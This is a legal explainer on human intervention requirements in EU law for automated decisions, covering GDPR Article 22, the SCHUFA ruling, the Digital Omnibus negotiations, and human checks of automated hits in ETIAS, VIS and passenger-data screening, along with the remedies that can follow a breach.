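# Human intervention requirements in EU law and the consequences of breaching them

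## What does EU law mean by human intervention, and what can follow from a breach?

A human intervention requirement is a legal rule that gives a person some part in a decision that a machine makes or prepares. Depending on the rule, that person takes the decision, checks it before it takes effect, reconsiders it when someone complains, or supervises the system that produces it. European Union law contains many such rules, which bind banks, border authorities, police forces, online platforms and employers. The EU legislature wrote them over three decades for different purposes, and no single act defines human intervention for all of them. Few of the acts regulate what happens to a decision if no human was involved or the human merely approved the system's output.

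Three invented cases illustrate the problem. In the first, a traveller applies online for authorisation to enter the EU. The system compares the traveller's data with databases and reports a hit, which is a match with a record or a risk rule. An official who is required to check the hit confirms it without reading the file, and the authority refuses the authorisation. In the second, a credit agency's software gives a loan applicant a score below the bank's threshold, and the bank rejects the application without any employee looking at anything else. In the third, a delivery platform's software classifies some of a meal courier's deliveries as fraudulent and closes the courier's account overnight.

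### From a French scandal to the GDPR

The idea entered data protection law in France. In the 1970s a news report revealed that the French government wanted to link everything it held on each citizen through a single identifier, in a database called SAFARI. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces how the scandal led to a data protection law. The government's draft of August 1976 banned completely automated decisions by courts and public administrations, and parliament extended the ban to private organisations. Hardly anyone was making such decisions yet, but the parliamentary report pointed to "crime coefficients" in the United States. It acknowledged that human decisions are fallible too, and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

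Under Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), a court decision that assessed human behaviour could not be based on automated profiling. An administrative or private decision could not be based *solely* on it. A judge therefore could not use a profile at all, but an official or a bank could if the decision also rested on something else. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the data and the reasoning. Article 2 contained no rule on what happened to a decision that broke it.

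According to Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, less than a handful of countries had copied the French before the EU acted, among them Portugal and Spain. The European Commission proposed an EU-wide rule in 1990, arguing that people would lose all influence over institutions that judged them by their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that software output looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. According to its commentary that year, a bank could grant loans on a score alone, but after a bad score it had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

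The rule became Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. It gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal effects for them or significantly affected them, if the decision was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things like their creditworthiness or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Bygrave called the right a "house of cards" because it did not apply if any one of its conditions was missing.

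Much still depends on the word "solely". Read literally, it would exclude every decision, because people write the programs. Bygrave therefore proposed that a decision is solely automated when no person has any real influence on the outcome. He included decisions formally attributed to a person who never actively assessed the machine's result, which is exactly what happened with the official in the traveller's case. In his reading, someone who successfully invoked Article 15 could make the controller (the body that decides why and how to process personal data, and is therefore responsible for compliance) critically review the criteria behind the decision, but the controller did not have to change them.

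The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018, and its Article 22 now contains the right. According to Djeffal, the European Parliament wanted a broader right during the drafting, one that covered profiling measures based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and required a human assessment with an explanation of the result. The final compromise left out "predominantly", so there is still dispute over how much a human must do before a decision is no longer based "solely" on automated processing.

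Other EU laws have since added similar provisions. Article 24 of Regulation 2018/1725 repeats the right for people who deal with the EU's own institutions, a separate directive covers the police, and newer acts cover online content, platform work, consumer credit and AI systems. The GDPR itself may change again. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position on simplifying the data protection rules. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the package, known as the Digital Omnibus, had then gone into negotiations with the other institutions.

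### Four designs

Behind the varied wording there are four basic designs, and they differ in what counts as a breach.

One requirement bans solely automated decisions. An organisation breaches it by making such a decision at all, unless an exception applies. Another requires a human check before a decision takes effect, as in the traveller's case. The system may produce a result, but the result should stay provisional until someone has looked at it. The organisation breaches this requirement if nobody makes the check or if the check consists of just a click.

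Where the law instead gives people a right to request human intervention afterwards, an organisation may lawfully automate the decision, which takes effect immediately. There is no breach until the person asks for reconsideration and the organisation refuses, ignores the request or runs the case through the same software again. That makes it harder to argue that the decision was defective from the start.

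Article 14 of the AI Act takes the remaining approach, a duty to build and staff a system so that humans can oversee it. An organisation can breach this duty even if none of its decisions were wrong. A person affected by a wrong decision may also struggle to show that poor staffing caused it.

One provision can combine several types of human intervention requirement. Under the GDPR, a bank that relies on the exception for contracts may automate a loan decision, but it must offer the applicant human intervention on request. Whether the bank needed the exception and whether it offered human intervention are separate questions, possibly with separate consequences.

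*Proceduralizing control and discretion* (Koulu, 2020) summarises the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which sorted the options in a similar way. A human could validate an output before it took effect (such as the rejection of a social security application), review it afterwards (such as an automated refusal of a credit card), or monitor the running system with a stop button available. Designers could also build in limits, such as making a driverless car return control to the driver in certain situations. Monitoring and built-in limits belong to the duty to build and staff a system properly, and the list does not include the ban.

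*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a simpler test: would there have been a decision without the human? There would not if the computer acts only once a human approves, but there would if it acts unless a human vetoes within a short time. The ban, as lawyers widely read it, and the prior check both call for human approval. A right to ask for human intervention afterwards and a duty of oversight call for something closer to a veto.

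The test is useful, but it does not catch rubber-stamping. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", so the official who confirmed the traveller's hit without reading it was also a gate. They recognise this and treat the human's position as only a precondition. The person also needs the capacity, information and authority to make that position count, which lawyers usually call meaningful involvement. Time should be added to these conditions, because an official with four seconds per file cannot exercise that authority in practice.

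Koulu explains why organisations may settle for less. They can easily use digital traces to show that a user was in the loop and pressed the button. This makes human oversight attractive as a procedural safeguard, but it also means that oversight can decay into an "empty procedural shell". If the traveller complained, the authority would produce this kind of log entry.

### Intervention, review and oversight

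EU legislation does not give each design its own name. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Schwemer and Koivisto, Verfassungsblog, 2025) compares the main acts and identifies three terms. The AI Act uses "oversight", the GDPR uses "intervention", and "review" describes what happens when users complain about the removal of online content. For such complaints, the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, refers to "appropriately qualified staff".

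The terms also overlap. Under the AI Act, an overseer must be able to intervene, among other things. The White Paper's "oversight" included a post-decision "review" that would enable "intervention".

In ordinary usage, "human intervention" can serve as the general term for a person taking part in an automated decision or reconsidering it. "Human review" can then mean reconsidering a decision or match that a system has already produced, and "human oversight" can mean supervising a running system, with the power to disregard its output or stop it.

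Schwemer and Koivisto suggest that the legislature define oversight, intervention and review more clearly, consolidating the definitions from the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR so that laws for particular sectors could apply them. They see the EU's current round of simplification as a good time to do this. They also acknowledge that clearer definitions would not settle when a human should be involved, or whether that human achieves anything. Definitions alone would also not provide a remedy, because a court would still have to decide what to do with a decision that nobody had reviewed.

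### Which law supplies the consequence

The answer depends first on whether the act is a regulation or a directive. The GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act are regulations, which apply directly in every member state, so a person can rely on their text against an organisation they bind. The laws on platform work and consumer credit are directives, which oblige member states to reach a result but leave them to write the national rules. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so the courier would normally have to rely on the national law that implements it.

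Directives leave room for differences between national laws. According to *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022), Belgium implemented Article 15 of the 1995 Directive as a prohibition, while Sweden gave people a right to opt out. The same fully automated refusal could therefore be unlawful from the outset in Belgium but lawful in Sweden until the person objected.

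The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what EU acts mean. It usually does this when a national court suspends a case and sends it a question. The Court interprets the EU rule, and the national court then decides the case. The *SCHUFA* judgment, for example, answered a German court's question about credit scoring. The Court can also annul acts of the EU's own institutions, but it does not annul a national visa refusal or reopen a bank's file on a loan applicant.

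Where EU law imposes a duty but does not specify the remedy for a breach, national law determines it. Lawyers call this national procedural autonomy, and the Court set out the basic rule in its 1976 *Rewe* judgment. Two conditions apply. Under the principle of equivalence, national rules may not treat a claim based on EU law less favourably than a similar domestic claim. Under the principle of effectiveness, they may not make it impossible or excessively difficult to exercise the EU right. The law reporter ICLR records the Court applying both conditions to an Austrian law on court deadlines during the COVID-19 pandemic, which applied without distinction to all civil cases.

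If a country's courts set aside any administrative decision taken without a compulsory expert opinion, and a missing human check is a comparable defect, the principle of equivalence suggests that they should also set aside the traveller's refusal. In a country whose courts overlook such defects when the outcome would have been the same, the traveller might lose, unless that approach left the EU right with no practical force. The same breach of an EU rule can therefore have different consequences in different member states.

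### The possible consequences

Six consequences come into question, and several can follow from one breach:

- **Nullity:** the law treats the decision as never having had effect.
- **Annulment:** a court sets aside a decision that had effect until then.
- **A new decision:** the organisation must decide again, with a human who really takes part.
- **Compensation:** the organisation pays the person for the harm.
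- **A regulator's order:** an authority makes the organisation change or stop a practice, or delete data.
- **A fine:** the organisation pays a penalty, none of which goes to the person.

Regulators used their powers even under the old Article 15. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna report that the French data protection authority ordered universities to bring meaningful human intervention into an admission system, and that an Italian car-sharing company had to pay €60,000 over personalised prices. In the more than 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents they examined, regulators who found automated decision-making unlawful almost always added specific orders to any fine. Such orders mostly concern the practice, so they may help later applicants a lot without helping the person who complained.

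Individuals need different remedies. The traveller wants the refusal annulled, though the authority could then examine the file properly and refuse again. Striking down the bank's rejection would still leave the loan applicant without a loan, so a new decision would be more useful. For the courier, the date from which the closure is invalid matters most. If the closure never had legal effect, the contract continued throughout, and the courier may have grounds to claim weeks of lost earnings.

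## When does a decision breach the human intervention rules of the GDPR?

Article 22 of the GDPR contains a ban, three exceptions, a set of safeguards and an extra limit for sensitive data. Paragraph 1 gives a person "the right not to be subject to" a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The loan applicant's rejection almost exactly matches the first example. The recital does not mention couriers, but a courier who loses a platform account also loses the income from it, so the platform would find it hard to argue that the effect is insignificant.

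Paragraph 2 lifts the ban in three cases:

- **Contract:** the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- **Law:** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion.
- **Consent:** the person has explicitly agreed.

The contract exception applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. Banks assessed loans by hand long before they had scoring software, so a bank cannot easily argue that only software can do it. It would have to point to volume, speed or consistency. The Article 29 Working Party, the former group of EU data protection authorities, said in its 2018 guidelines that automation is not necessary if other effective and less intrusive means exist. The Court of Justice has interpreted the same word strictly in Article 6, the GDPR's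 general list of legal grounds. In its 2023 *Meta Platforms* judgment, it required the processing to be objectively indispensable to the contract. Relying on consent instead is also difficult, because consent must be freely given, and an applicant who gets no loan without accepting the software has little choice.

Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on contract or consent must offer at least human intervention "on the part of the controller", a chance for the person to express a view, and a way to contest the decision. The human must act for the organisation that made the decision, so an outside complaints body does not satisfy the rule. Under Article 12, the controller must provide these safeguards free of charge and normally has one month to respond to a request.

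Article 22(3) does not cover decisions authorised by law. If a computer refuses someone's benefit claim under a statute, they have to look in that statute for a right to human intervention. Under Recital 71, human intervention should be available "in any case", but recitals are not binding.

Paragraph 4 limits the use of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions. An automated decision may use such data only if the person explicitly consents or a law that serves a substantial public interest allows it, and suitable safeguards are required in both cases. A life insurer that automatically rejects applicants because of their medical history therefore cannot rely on contractual necessity alone.

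### Three breaches that look alike

A person usually sees only a refusal and no sign of a human. The decision may have breached the GDPR's human intervention rules in one of three ways.

If no exception applies, the automated decision itself is unlawful, and offering a review afterwards does not change this. The delivery platform would probably rely on its contract with the courier. It would then have to explain why it could not suspend the account for a day while an employee looked at the deliveries.

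The bank can also breach the rules if an exception applies but no human is available. Suppose the bank can show that automation was necessary, and the applicant asks for a person to look at the file. If the bank ignores the request or just reruns the model, it has breached Article 22(3), but it is less clear whether the original refusal was also unlawful.

The wording of Article 22 suggests that a missing human review does not in itself make a refusal based on contract or consent unlawful. For those two exceptions, the safeguards appear in a separate paragraph, as an additional duty. For decisions authorised by law, they are part of the exception, so a law without them cannot authorise such decisions. However, paragraph 3 obliges the controller to "implement" the safeguards, which implies that a working procedure must exist before anyone complains. A bank with no staff able to reopen a file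 would be in breach from the first day. An applicant could also argue that such a bank cannot use the exception at all. If that is right, the refusal was unlawful from the start. Otherwise, the natural remedy is to carry out the missing review.

In the remaining situation, a human signed off on the decision without really reviewing it. Article 22 has no separate rule against rubber-stamping, so the decision still counts as solely automated and again breaches the ban unless an exception applied. If one did, the signature does not invalidate the decision under Article 22, but the bank has probably misinformed its customers, since Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to disclose automated decision-making. If the employee who later handles a complaint merely repeats the result, that breaches Article 22(3).

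### A prohibition or a right to object?

Lawyers argued for years over whether Article 22(1) prohibits automated decisions or only lets people refuse them. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) explains how the answer affects when a controller breaks the law. If Article 22(1) is a prohibition, a controller without an exception breaks the law by using the system, and a regulator can fine it even if nobody was harmed. If it is a right, the controller may automate decisions as long as it can also make them without the system, and it breaks the law only if it ignores a person's demand that it do so when no exception applies.

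The text gives some support to the second reading. Paragraph 1 uses the word "right", and Article 22 is in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of individuals, directly after the right to object. Where the legislature wanted a ban, it used explicit wording, as in Article 9, under which the processing of sensitive data "shall be prohibited". Thouvenin and colleagues adopted the second reading, though two of them had taken the opposite view in 2018. Their deciding reasons were the purpose of Article 22 and its fit with the AI Act, which was still a draft when they wrote. The AI Act argument has force, because that act allows high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, on conditions, and it would be odd if the GDPR generally banned the decisions they produce.

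Most scholars disagreed, and so did the regulators. The Working Party's guidelines treated paragraph 1 as a prohibition, which protects people automatically, including those who never learn that a machine decided their case. Supporters of this view also pointed out that the European Parliament had proposed a right to "object" to profiling, but the final text did not keep that word. If paragraph 1 only let people request a human decision, the exceptions would also have hardly any function. People to whom no exception applies would be little better off than those under the contract exception, who can already request human intervention.

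National courts also tended to treat Article 22 as a general prohibition, without explaining why. Thouvenin and colleagues found three that had done so: the Austrian Federal Administrative Court, in a case on software that rated jobseekers' prospects, and the district courts of The Hague and Amsterdam. The Amsterdam case concerned the taxi platform Ola's automated deductions from drivers' pay, which were litigated over several rounds.

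In *SCHUFA*, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice sided with the regulators. It held that Article 22(1) lays down a prohibition in principle, and that a person does not need to invoke an infringement individually. The Court did not discuss the arguments for the other reading at length.

A bank that rejects an applicant by software, with no exception to rely on, acts unlawfully when it makes the decision. The applicant does not have to object first and cannot lose the protection by staying silent. The Swedish approach under the old directive, which required the person to opt out, is therefore no longer available. For the courier, the closure would be unlawful from the night it happened, not from the day of the first complaint, which matters for any claim for lost earnings.

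However, a decision that is unlawful from the start may still have legal effect. The Court said that the GDPR forbids the decision, but it did not say that a loan refusal, a dismissal or an administrative act in breach of the ban is void, and Article 22 contains no such rule.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit information agency that calculates scores predicting how likely a person is to pay, and sells them to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weighting as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to do business with. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state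 of Hesse, who took no action, and she then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

There was a real risk that neither SCHUFA nor the bank would be responsible. SCHUFA's process was fully automated, but the company said that it made no decisions. The bank did, but one of its employees had the final say, according to Noguera's *Introductory Note* to the case (2024). Companies had generally assumed that a human at this last step kept the whole process outside Article 22.

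The Court applied three conditions: there must be a "decision", it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly, so that it can include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated, and it is clearly profiling. On the third condition, the referring court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

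The result is the "draws strongly" test. A credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection. If the score were mere preparation, Article 22 would not apply to the agency, and the bank usually could not explain the score because it does not know how the agency calculated it. (What the agency must explain was the subject of a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.)

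Having a human make the final decision therefore does not necessarily prevent an earlier automated step from breaching the rules. Noguera expects this to apply in insurance, housing, health and employment, where organisations also buy scores and rankings. A recruiter who interviews only the candidates above an agency's cut-off may be in a similar position to the bank.

The test is also hard to apply because the Court did not define "strongly". It was enough that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, but it is unclear whether the test covers a lender that departs from the score in one case out of five. The lawfulness of the agency's conduct therefore depends on how its customers use the score, which it may not know. The agency also needs an exception. It normally has no loan contract with the applicant, but paragraph 2 refers to a contract with "a" controller, so the bank's contract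 is arguably enough.

Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which covers scoring, might have served as authorisation by law. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the section was compatible with EU law, and the Court left that question to the national judges. The Court added that if the section were found incompatible, SCHUFA would automatically infringe the prohibition.

In the loan applicant's case there may be two automated decisions, the agency's score and the bank's rejection, because nobody at the bank considered anything other than the score. The applicant can pursue either organisation, but succeeding against the agency alone would not reverse the rejection. The bank would still have to be persuaded or ordered to reconsider it.

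### When does a human's involvement count?

*SCHUFA* was about a score that determined what a human did, and the judgment does not list what a human must do for the involvement to be real. Regulators have set out those requirements. Under the Working Party's guidelines, controllers cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

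The Dutch data protection authority gave more detail in a consultation it opened in March 2025. It warned against merely symbolic human intervention and noted that time pressure, lack of knowledge or an unclear screen can affect the outcome. It asked about the people involved, the technology, the work process and the organisation's governance. On this approach, the assessment depends far more on what an official sees and how many files are waiting than on the official's job title.

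The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, followed in May 2026. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* turns these general ideas into things that an auditor could look for:

- **Authority:** the task description expressly allows the operator to override the system, and operators can halt it altogether without fear of reprisal.
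- **Competence:** staff know the subject and receive training that includes known failures and the tendency to trust machines too much. Managers periodically test how they decide without the system.
- **Information:** operators get a plain-language account of the system's logic or of the reasons for the output under review, and a score showing how confident the system is.
- **Time:** each shift has a maximum workload, and operators do nothing else while they supervise.

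For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the checklist calls for more than one person to check the case independently. It also calls for the organisation to record every override and sample the decision logs, for example 10% of them. To counter boredom, supervisors rotate between tasks, and testers insert artificial errors to see whether anyone notices.

The official who confirmed the traveller's hit without opening the file would not meet most of these requirements, even with full power to reject the hit. The bank could fail for a different reason if it gave a well-trained employee only the score and the threshold.

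Neither document is a legal test. The EDPS describes its checklist as a self-assessment tool that is not designed for formal compliance assessment, and it leaves open when the law requires human oversight. An organisation could miss several items and still have a human who really decides. For example, a small authority might have three experienced caseworkers and no performance indicators. More worryingly, an organisation could complete all the training and keep perfect logs while its staff accept the machine's output every time. The checklist is best used as a set of questions about a particular decision. It also usefully warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in operation yet.

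### The parallel rules for police and EU institutions

The Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) applies instead of the GDPR when the police process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Article 11 of the directive differs from Article 22 of the GDPR in four respects.

The Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to ensure that solely automated decisions are "prohibited", so the dispute over whether the GDPR's rule is a prohibition or a right that the person must invoke never arose there. The directive covers decisions that have an *adverse* legal effect or significantly affect the person, which leaves out purely favourable legal effects. The only exception is for decisions authorised by EU or national law, so the police cannot rely on a contract or on the suspect's consent. The authorising law must provide appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human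 intervention from the controller. Under the GDPR, a law that authorises automated decisions must lay down "suitable measures", but the GDPR does not expressly require these to include human intervention.

Article 11 is also stricter on discrimination. It forbids profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, even if a human signs the decision. The national law that implements the directive may cover remedies in more detail than the directive does.

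Article 24 of Regulation 2018/1725, which applies to the EU's own institutions, closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR, with the same three exceptions and minimum safeguards. The main difference is that only EU law, not national law, can authorise an automated decision. *SCHUFA* should apply to Article 24 too. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) recalls that, under the Court's case law, provisions of the two regulations that follow the same principles should have the same interpretation. An EU agency that shortlists job candidates by software alone would therefore also face a prohibition, with the EDPS as its regulator.

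### What would the Digital Omnibus change?

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a new Article 22 that no longer mentions a right. Under the proposal, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. These exceptions already exist, but the proposal adds that the contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

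EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The tone does change, because the sentence now begins with what organisations may do, but the word "only" still forbids everything outside the exceptions, arguably more plainly than the current text. The addition to the contract exception matters more. At present the loan applicant can argue that automation was not necessary because an employee could have assessed the application. Under the Commission's text that argument would fail. An accompanying recital would require the controller to choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but not to compare them with assessment by a person. The safeguards would remain, so the applicant could still ask for human intervention afterwards, but in practice the bank's duty would shift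 from justifying the automation to offering a review.

The member states' governments at first resisted the redesign of Article 22. A draft of 20 February 2026 from the Council presidency appears to have dropped it, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. But the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft mandate dated 22 June, amends Article 22 again. On its most natural reading, it restores the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions but keeps the looser contract exception. Its recital repeats that a human's ability to take the decision does not stop the controller from automating it. Restoring the word "right" would not undo *SCHUFA*, because the Court read that same wording as a prohibition.

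The Council took the June draft off its agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an account by the industry association AAVIT. Ambassadors agreed the final mandate (document 14756/26) on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). White's summary of the mandate's GDPR changes covers the definition of personal data, sensitive data and AI training, but not Article 22. The June draft therefore shows which way the governments were moving, but is not a reliable source for the wording they agreed in October.

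The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, and negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it does. Rijo noted that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) described the camps as still far apart. Rudl reported that Parliament expected to settle its position in February. Until a new text applies, organisations have to meet the present standard of necessity, and a later amendment would not normally make their earlier refusals lawful.

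## Where must a human check automated matches at borders and in policing?

EU border and police laws generally let software clear people, but require a human check before anyone is put at a disadvantage. The EU's planned travel permit system will approve most applications without an official seeing them, but only an official may refuse one. National units may screen whole flights automatically, but someone must review each hit before the police act on it. These laws are more specific than the GDPR about who must check a match and what records that person must make.

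### An ETIAS application, step by step

The traveller whose file nobody read was applying through a system like the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). People who can visit the Schengen area without a visa, such as British and American tourists, will need to get an ETIAS authorisation online before they travel.

ETIAS is not in operation as of December 2026, so no court has yet reviewed an ETIAS refusal. The official website used to list the launch for the last quarter of 2026. In August, The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reported that the site now offered only several months' notice of the date. According to *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026), the EU had still not announced a date by 17 October. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) attributes the delay to problems with the Entry/Exit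 System, the new register of border crossings.

According to Karaiskou and Vavoula in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, applicants must disclose their identity and passport details, education, occupation, any criminal convictions, travel to conflict zones and any past order to leave a country. The system does not take fingerprints or photographs.

The software then checks the application against the EU's databases, including the Schengen Information System (SIS), which holds alerts on wanted people, entry bans and lost passports. It also searches Europol data, two Interpol databases and a watchlist of people suspected of terrorism or serious crime, or thought likely to commit it. Finally, it applies screening rules, which are risk profiles made up of age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. A database hit points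 to a record that may be about the traveller, whereas a screening rule hit means only that the traveller resembles people who caused problems in the past, for example by overstaying.

If there is no hit, the system issues the authorisation automatically. *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Fundamental Rights* (2024) cites an official estimate that this will happen in about 97% of cases, leaving about 3% for a human. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, argues that Article 22 of the GDPR also covers the automatic approvals, because the article is not limited to adverse decisions. That is probably right, but EU law authorises these approvals, and people who receive one have little reason to complain.

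If there is a hit, the file goes to the ETIAS Central Unit, which is part of Frontex, the EU's border agency. Under Article 22 of the ETIAS Regulation, its staff have 12 hours to verify that the application data match the record or rule that triggered the hit. If the data do not match, the staff delete the false hit, and the system issues the authorisation unless another hit remains. This step should catch namesakes and typing errors, but it does not assess whether the traveller is dangerous. It achieves very little for screening rules, because staff are confirming details such as the applicant's age, job and city, which the software is unlikely to have got wrong.

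A confirmed hit goes to a National Unit, usually that of the member state that supplied the data. If no member state supplied the data, as when a screening rule produces the hit, the country where the traveller plans to stay first is responsible. Article 26 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) requires the National Unit to process the application manually and issue or refuse the authorisation.

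How much the official can decide depends on the hit. If SIS lists the passport as lost, stolen or invalidated, or contains an alert refusing the traveller entry, the unit must refuse. The official can still check whether the alert concerns the right person, but has no discretion beyond that. For other hits, the official must assess the risk and may decide either way. The regulation expressly bans the unit from deciding automatically on the basis of a hit against the screening rules, and requires it to assess the risks individually in all cases.

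The National Unit can ask the applicant for more documents or, exceptionally, an interview. If another state's data contributed to the hit, the unit must consult that state and refuse the application if the state's opinion is negative. Unless the unit requests documents or an interview, the whole procedure should take no more than 96 hours.

Article 26 also requires the system to log automatically the date and time of each operation, the data linked to the hit and the staff member who assessed the risk. That person must record the result and the justification for the decision. In the traveller's case, the log would look normal because it would show that an official handled the file. The written justification would reveal more about the assessment, especially if it only repeated the hit.

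The traveller receives a refusal by email, on a standard form that gives the grounds and explains how to appeal. Appeals go through the country that refused, under its national law. The regulation does not specify what happens to a refusal if the manual processing was missing or worthless, so national rules on annulment decide that. Applying again is a poor substitute for an appeal, because the system compares new applications with earlier refusals and the old refusal would produce a hit.

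### Visa applications and linked identities

The Visa Information System (VIS) holds data on people who apply for visas. A reform adopted in 2021 adds automated comparisons and risk profiles similar to those in ETIAS. A caseworker must still handle every application, even if there is no hit, and examine matters the software does not cover, such as the purpose of the trip and whether the applicant can pay for it. Staff must verify any hit manually, and the revised VIS Regulation repeats the ban on automatic decisions based on a risk profile.

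A visa is therefore unlikely to be refused without any human involvement. It is more likely that a caseworker reads the rest of the file carefully but accepts the hit without question. VIS also matches biometric data, which ETIAS does not collect. The AI Act has a separate rule requiring two people to check some biometric identifications.

The interoperability regulations of 2019 connect the EU's border, migration and police databases. One of the new tools, the Multiple Identity Detector, looks for people who appear in several databases under different identities. It labels the links between records by colour, as Vavoula (2024), in *Algorithmic Accountability Through the “Human over the Loop”*, explains. The software creates a white link if the records clearly belong to the same person, and a yellow link if the identity is unclear. An official must then verify each yellow link manually and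 turn it into one of three colours:

- **Green:** the records belong to different people, such as twins.
- **White:** the records belong to the same person, who has done nothing wrong.
- **Red:** someone is using several identities without justification, or using another person's identity.

So only a human can create a red link. Article 32 of the regulations also provides that no legal consequence may follow solely from the existence of a red link. A consulate that sees one must look at the underlying data before it refuses a visa. This is unusually clear for a human intervention rule because it covers the effect of the match as well as the duty to check it. But the regulations do not specify whether a refusal based solely on a red link is void, can be annulled or only has to be reconsidered.

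### Air passenger data

Under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016, airlines send booking data to a passenger information unit in each member state to combat terrorism and serious crime. The data include the itinerary, contact details, means of payment and baggage. Before passengers arrive or depart, the unit's software checks this data against databases or preset criteria, such as suspicious travel patterns.

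Article 6 of the directive requires the unit to review every hit individually "by non-automated means" to check whether the police or another competent authority needs to act. Under Article 7, those authorities may not rely on the automated processing alone to take a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person or significantly affects them.

The two rules bind different bodies. Suppose the software flags a passenger, the unit forwards the hit without reviewing it, and border police hold the passenger until the connecting flight has left. The unit has breached Article 6. If the police acted on the hit alone, they have also breached Article 7. If they first questioned the passenger and found independent grounds for suspicion, their decision did not rest only on the software, but the unit is still in breach.

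### What the Court required in *Ligue des droits humains*

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. On 21 June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it strictly. The human review was an important reason the Court accepted such extensive screening.

Mohay (2025) explains in *Algorithmic immigration control?* that the Court expected a fairly substantial margin of error because the software works with unverified data. The Court had figures showing that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found at least five out of six people identified by the software to be false positives. Without the review, most of the people reported to the police would have been wrongly identified.

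The Court therefore required member states to lay down clear and precise rules to guide the reviewers, and each unit to set objective criteria for them. Reviewers must be able to use these to verify whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing was discriminatory. The Court wanted reviewers in the same unit to treat similar hits alike.

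The unit may not pass a hit on if the review produces nothing that could justify a reasonable suspicion, or if the unit has reason to believe that the result is discriminatory. The authorities that receive a hit must take the human review into account and, where relevant, prefer it to the software's result. The unit must document all its processing, including the human review, so that supervisors can check whether it was lawful.

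The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, which the Court read as excluding self-learning AI systems that change the criteria or their weight without human intervention and review. The Court was also concerned that such systems are opaque. If nobody can tell why the software flagged a passenger, the individual review becomes pointless and the passenger cannot effectively challenge the result. Mohay cites a commentator who reads the ruling as a de facto ban on machine learning in EU security systems. That goes somewhat too far, because a model left unchanged after training does not alter its own criteria, although the objection about opacity could still apply to it.

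The Court also held that passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. The authorities do not have to reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence behind the decision. The passenger must also be able to examine them, except where state security is at stake.

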